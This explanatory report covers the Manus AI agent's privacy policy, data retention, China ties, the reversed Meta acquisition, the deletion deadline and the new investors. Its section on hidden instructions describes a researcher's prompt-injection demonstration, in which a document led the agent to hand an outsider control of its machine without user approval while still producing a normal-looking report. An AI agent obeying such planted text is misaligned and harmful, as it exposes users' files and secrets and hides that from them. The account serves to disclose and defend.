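The job applicant whose assessment went to the wrong person never signed up for Manus, but the agent would still have handled their CV. While a chatbot mostly receives what people type or upload, an agent also gathers material as it works and produces new files, such as a ranking of ten named people with comments on each.

If a user signs in to a website in the agent's browser, whoever controls that browser session can often act as the user without knowing the password. Users can also connect accounts such as Gmail, Google Drive, the payment service Stripe and the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks*. A manager who connects Gmail to send ten emails may give the agent access to years of correspondence.

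### What the company collects and keeps

Manus' *Privacy Policy* (2025), last updated that April, states that Butterfly Effect collects names, email addresses and passwords, along with any personal information in users' instructions, uploaded files and results. The company also records device details, IP addresses and how people use the service.

Butterfly Effect promises not to sell this information or share it for targeted advertising. It may give the information to service providers, other companies in its group, regulators and government agencies, and may transfer it to a new owner in a sale. The clause on government requests doesn't specify which governments. If someone registers with a work email address, the company may also tell the employer that the account exists.

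The policy allows the company to use "communication content", which includes conversations with the chatbot, for research and for improving the service, but it doesn't mention model training. Uploaded files belong to a separate category, which the policy doesn't list for those purposes. Butterfly Effect might therefore leave files out, but a conversation about a CV can reveal much of what is in it. Customers can't tell from this wording whether their work will help train a model.

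Manus' *Data retention policy*, on Slack's website, lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as the models in use and reports a "zero data retention" agreement with their providers. Such an agreement normally stops a provider from keeping customers' data after processing a request, but it doesn't restrict what Butterfly Effect does with its own copies.

The 2025 privacy policy has no fixed time limits and allows the company to keep personal information for as long as it needs it. The Slack page gives specific periods:

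| Data | How long Manus keeps it |
|---|---|
| Browser sandbox, free plan | Up to 7 days after the last activity |
| Browser sandbox, paid plan | Up to 14 days after the last activity |
| Customer data on Amazon's cloud | Up to 60 days after the contract ends |
| Security logs on Amazon's cloud | 1 year |
| Support tickets | Indefinitely |
| Customer "instance" and debugging data in the support system | Indefinitely |

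The last row could matter a great deal, depending on what "instance" data includes, which the company doesn't define. But parts of the page look like a standard template, so it may not closely match Butterfly Effect's real systems. For example, it has rules for storage on company premises but states elsewhere that all data is on Amazon's cloud.

In *Will my personal data be deleted after I delete my account?*, Manus reserves the right to keep some personal information after users delete their accounts, for legal and accounting purposes and to prevent fraud.

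### China and the state bans

Four days after the launch, Axios' *New Chinese AI agent draws DeepSeek comparison* (2025) quoted Luiza Jarovsky, an AI and privacy expert, asking where Manus's servers were and whether data went to China. She noted that Manus seemed to present itself as a Chinese company while keeping a legal entity in Singapore.

The April 2025 privacy policy allowed user data to be stored worldwide. It gave the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States as examples and ruled out no country. The company did distance itself from China that year. After the American investment firm Benchmark invested $75 million, the company closed its offices in Beijing and Wuhan and blocked visitors with Chinese IP addresses, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026).

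Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) addresses storage more directly, giving the locations as the United States and Singapore. The Slack page gives only the United States. Neither mentions China, but a government can also put pressure on the people who run a company, wherever its servers are. When Beijing later reviewed the sale to Meta, Chinese authorities reportedly told two of the co-founders not to leave the country, according to Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage* (2026). That shows influence over the founders, but it isn't evidence that the authorities asked for or received users' data.

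At least two American states barred Manus. Tennessee banned it from the state network on 6 March 2025, the day Manus launched. The governor's office's announcement, *Gov. Lee Bans Manus, DeepSeek AI Platforms on Tennessee State Network* (2025), justified the decision by citing direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party and threats to data privacy and cyber security. It also wrongly called Manus "Alibaba-owned", perhaps because Manus used Alibaba models.

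Alabama followed on 26 March with a ban covering its network and state-owned devices. The governor cited Manus's and DeepSeek's "affiliation with the Chinese government and vast data-collection capabilities", according to National Law Review's *More States Ban Foreign AI Tools on Government Devices* (2025). Yellowhammer News' *Governor Ivey orders ban on Chinese-affiliated AI platforms from state IT systems* reports that the governor was following a recommendation from a state task force on generative AI, which had finished its report the day before.

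A state has good reason to be careful about where its employees upload residents' records. But Tennessee almost certainly had not examined Manus, an invitation-only product released that same afternoon, and it got the owner wrong. The bans show distrust of Chinese technology companies but very little about how Manus handled data.

### Instructions hidden in a document

Security researchers found a more concrete problem called prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text hidden in a page, file or message for instructions. A language model receives the user's request and the document it is reading as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. An attacker could therefore manipulate the agent without the user's password by putting text where the agent will read it, such as in one of the ten CVs.

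Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, demonstrated a prompt injection attack on Manus in August 2025 in Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*. He found that a document with hidden instructions could lead the agent to give an outsider full control of the virtual machine it was working on. The outsider could then read any documents, code and stored secrets on it. Manus didn't ask the user to approve the steps that made this possible.

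Rehberger had reported the weaknesses to Butterfly Effect on 1 June 2025, using its ordinary support address because he could find no other channel. He exchanged further messages with the team and sent it a draft of his post before publishing, but when the post came out he still didn't know which weaknesses the company had fixed or intended to fix. He recommended limiting which websites the agent could contact, requiring human approval for consequential actions, and giving users clearer warnings.

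That same month, Rehberger published similar findings about ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules and several other products (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*). Rehberger's work therefore shows that Manus was vulnerable, but not that it was more vulnerable than its competitors.

Adversa AI, a security vendor, also refers to independent research in which attacks on Manus required no click from the user and could extract data through several routes, including connectors. Some of this research may be Rehberger's.

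Rehberger's attack was a demonstration, and there are no publicly known cases of a similar attack harming a Manus user. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent can follow a hidden instruction and still deliver a normal-looking report, so a victim might never notice.

The controls Manus has gained since then help only in part. Plan Mode lets the user approve a plan, but the agent may not open the harmful document until after that approval. Replacing a sandbox can shut an intruder out of the machine, but the intruder keeps any files already copied. Now that an incoming email can start a task, an attacker may not have to wait for the user to give Manus a document. Users can lower the risk by connecting only the accounts a task needs and disconnecting them afterwards.

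### The sale and Beijing's order

Meta bought Butterfly Effect on 29 December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Customers had little reason to expect disruption, because Butterfly Effect had promised to carry on as before, and RTTNews' *Meta Acquires AI Startup Manus* said it would stay in Singapore.

The privacy policy already allowed Butterfly Effect to transfer users' information to a buyer. Manus would also receive information from the Meta accounts of people who joined it with a Facebook account, according to Meta's *Manage your Manus AI connection in Accounts Center*. Neither company has made clear how much Manus customer data Meta received.

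On 27 April 2026, the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security prohibited Meta's investment in Manus and ordered the parties to revoke the acquisition, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, announced the decision in a single sentence.

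China prohibited the sale under security review rules that took effect in 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes this as probably the first publicly reported use of the rules to prohibit a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector. China applied them even though Manus had moved to Singapore.

The commission didn't explain its reasoning. ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* attributed the decision to apparent concern about the transfer of advanced technology. National security in this sense is about which country controls a technology and the data that comes with it. That is a separate issue from the safety of an autonomous agent, which might delete the wrong files or follow instructions in an attacker's email when nobody is checking.

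Beijing did not mention autonomy in its announcement. The same objection to a foreign buyer could have applied to an agent that asked permission before every step. The order is therefore not evidence that Manus behaves dangerously, and reversing the sale did not make it any safer to give the agent unsupervised access to a user's email.

Meta didn't contest the order. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reports that from the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. In an internal memo, Meta told employees to move existing projects to its own systems. These measures kept Meta's information away from Manus but didn't address what Meta might already hold about Manus's customers.

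### Twelve days to save the work

On 11 August, Butterfly Effect announced that it would delete data that some users had generated since the day of the sale. Affected users could back up their data until 7:59 a.m. Singapore time on 23 August. They would then lose access for two days and could restore their work from 8 a.m. on 25 August. Other users could carry on as normal.

At least one news report gave the wrong deadline for backing up data. Stanciuc (2026), in *China would not let Meta keep Manus*, told readers they had until 24 August, but the backup window closed on the evening of 22 August, New York time. Anyone who relied on the article could have lost data they meant to save.

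The company promised several reminders by email and in the app. But it had no email addresses for people who had registered through Apple or Facebook, so it could remind them only in the app. Those who left scheduled tasks running without opening the app could miss the reminders.

Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026) sets out what affected users stood to lose:

| Affected account | What Manus would delete | Who had to back up what |
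|---|---|---|
| Personal account from before the sale, with the same email address and user details | Tasks created or updated since the sale, and connector authorisations | The user: tasks |
| Personal account opened since the sale, or one whose email address or other user details had changed since then | The whole account and all its tasks | The user: account data first, then tasks |
| Team account whose owner had opened a personal account, or changed its details, since the sale | The whole team account and all its tasks | The team owner: personal and team accounts, then tasks |

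Under the rules, a long-standing customer who had only changed their email address in January could unexpectedly lose the whole account. A task from November was due for deletion if the user had updated it after the sale. In a team, an employee couldn't save their own work if the owner forgot to make a backup.

If the manager with the ten CVs opened an account in January 2026 and was among those affected, they would lose the ranking, the record of the task and the link to Gmail unless they had a backup. A backup would let them recover their work, but it would also be a new file full of applicants' personal details to keep safe, and an applicant might well have preferred the deletion.

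Some users would have lost websites that Manus had built, as well as documents, because the deletion covered both. Butterfly Effect cancelled affected subscriptions that had begun since the sale, gave partial refunds, and provided free access until the deletion started. It set no deadline for restoring a backup, but users who lost the backup file could not recover their data.

Butterfly Effect said the deletion was part of its separation from Meta and was necessary to comply with rules in "specific jurisdictions". It said there had been no security breach. Subscription Insider noted that the company named neither the jurisdictions nor the legal requirement. The Chinese technology news site 智东西 reported in *重磅！Manus官宣脱离Meta独立，真能重回原样吗？* (2026) that Manus was still unavailable in mainland China, so users there were probably not the main group affected.

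Strangely, the company was willing to take the same data back two days later. Perhaps regulators wanted the independent company to receive it from users rather than keep what it had collected under Meta, but that is a guess. The notice also didn't specify whether Meta had copies or would have to delete them, so a user could follow every instruction and still not know who had their files.

### Who owns Manus now

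Co-founders Xiao Hong, Yichao Ji and Zhang Tao, who leads product, stayed in charge when Manus became independent again in September, according to 智东西's *超33亿元！Manus拿下国内Agent创企最大单笔融资，腾讯投了* (2026).

On 8 October, Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and existing investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The valuation reported in Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026) is about twice the reported price of the sale to Meta.

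Dina (2026) reported in *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, was in talks in July to become the biggest shareholder. Tencent took part in the October round, but that doesn't establish that it became the biggest shareholder.

Officials who distrusted Manus in 2025 because of its links to China will probably not find this list of investors reassuring. But buying shares in a company doesn't by itself give an investor access to customers' files. The law and Butterfly Effect's privacy terms determine what the company may share, so customers who want to know who could receive their data would need to check the current terms as well as the list of shareholders.
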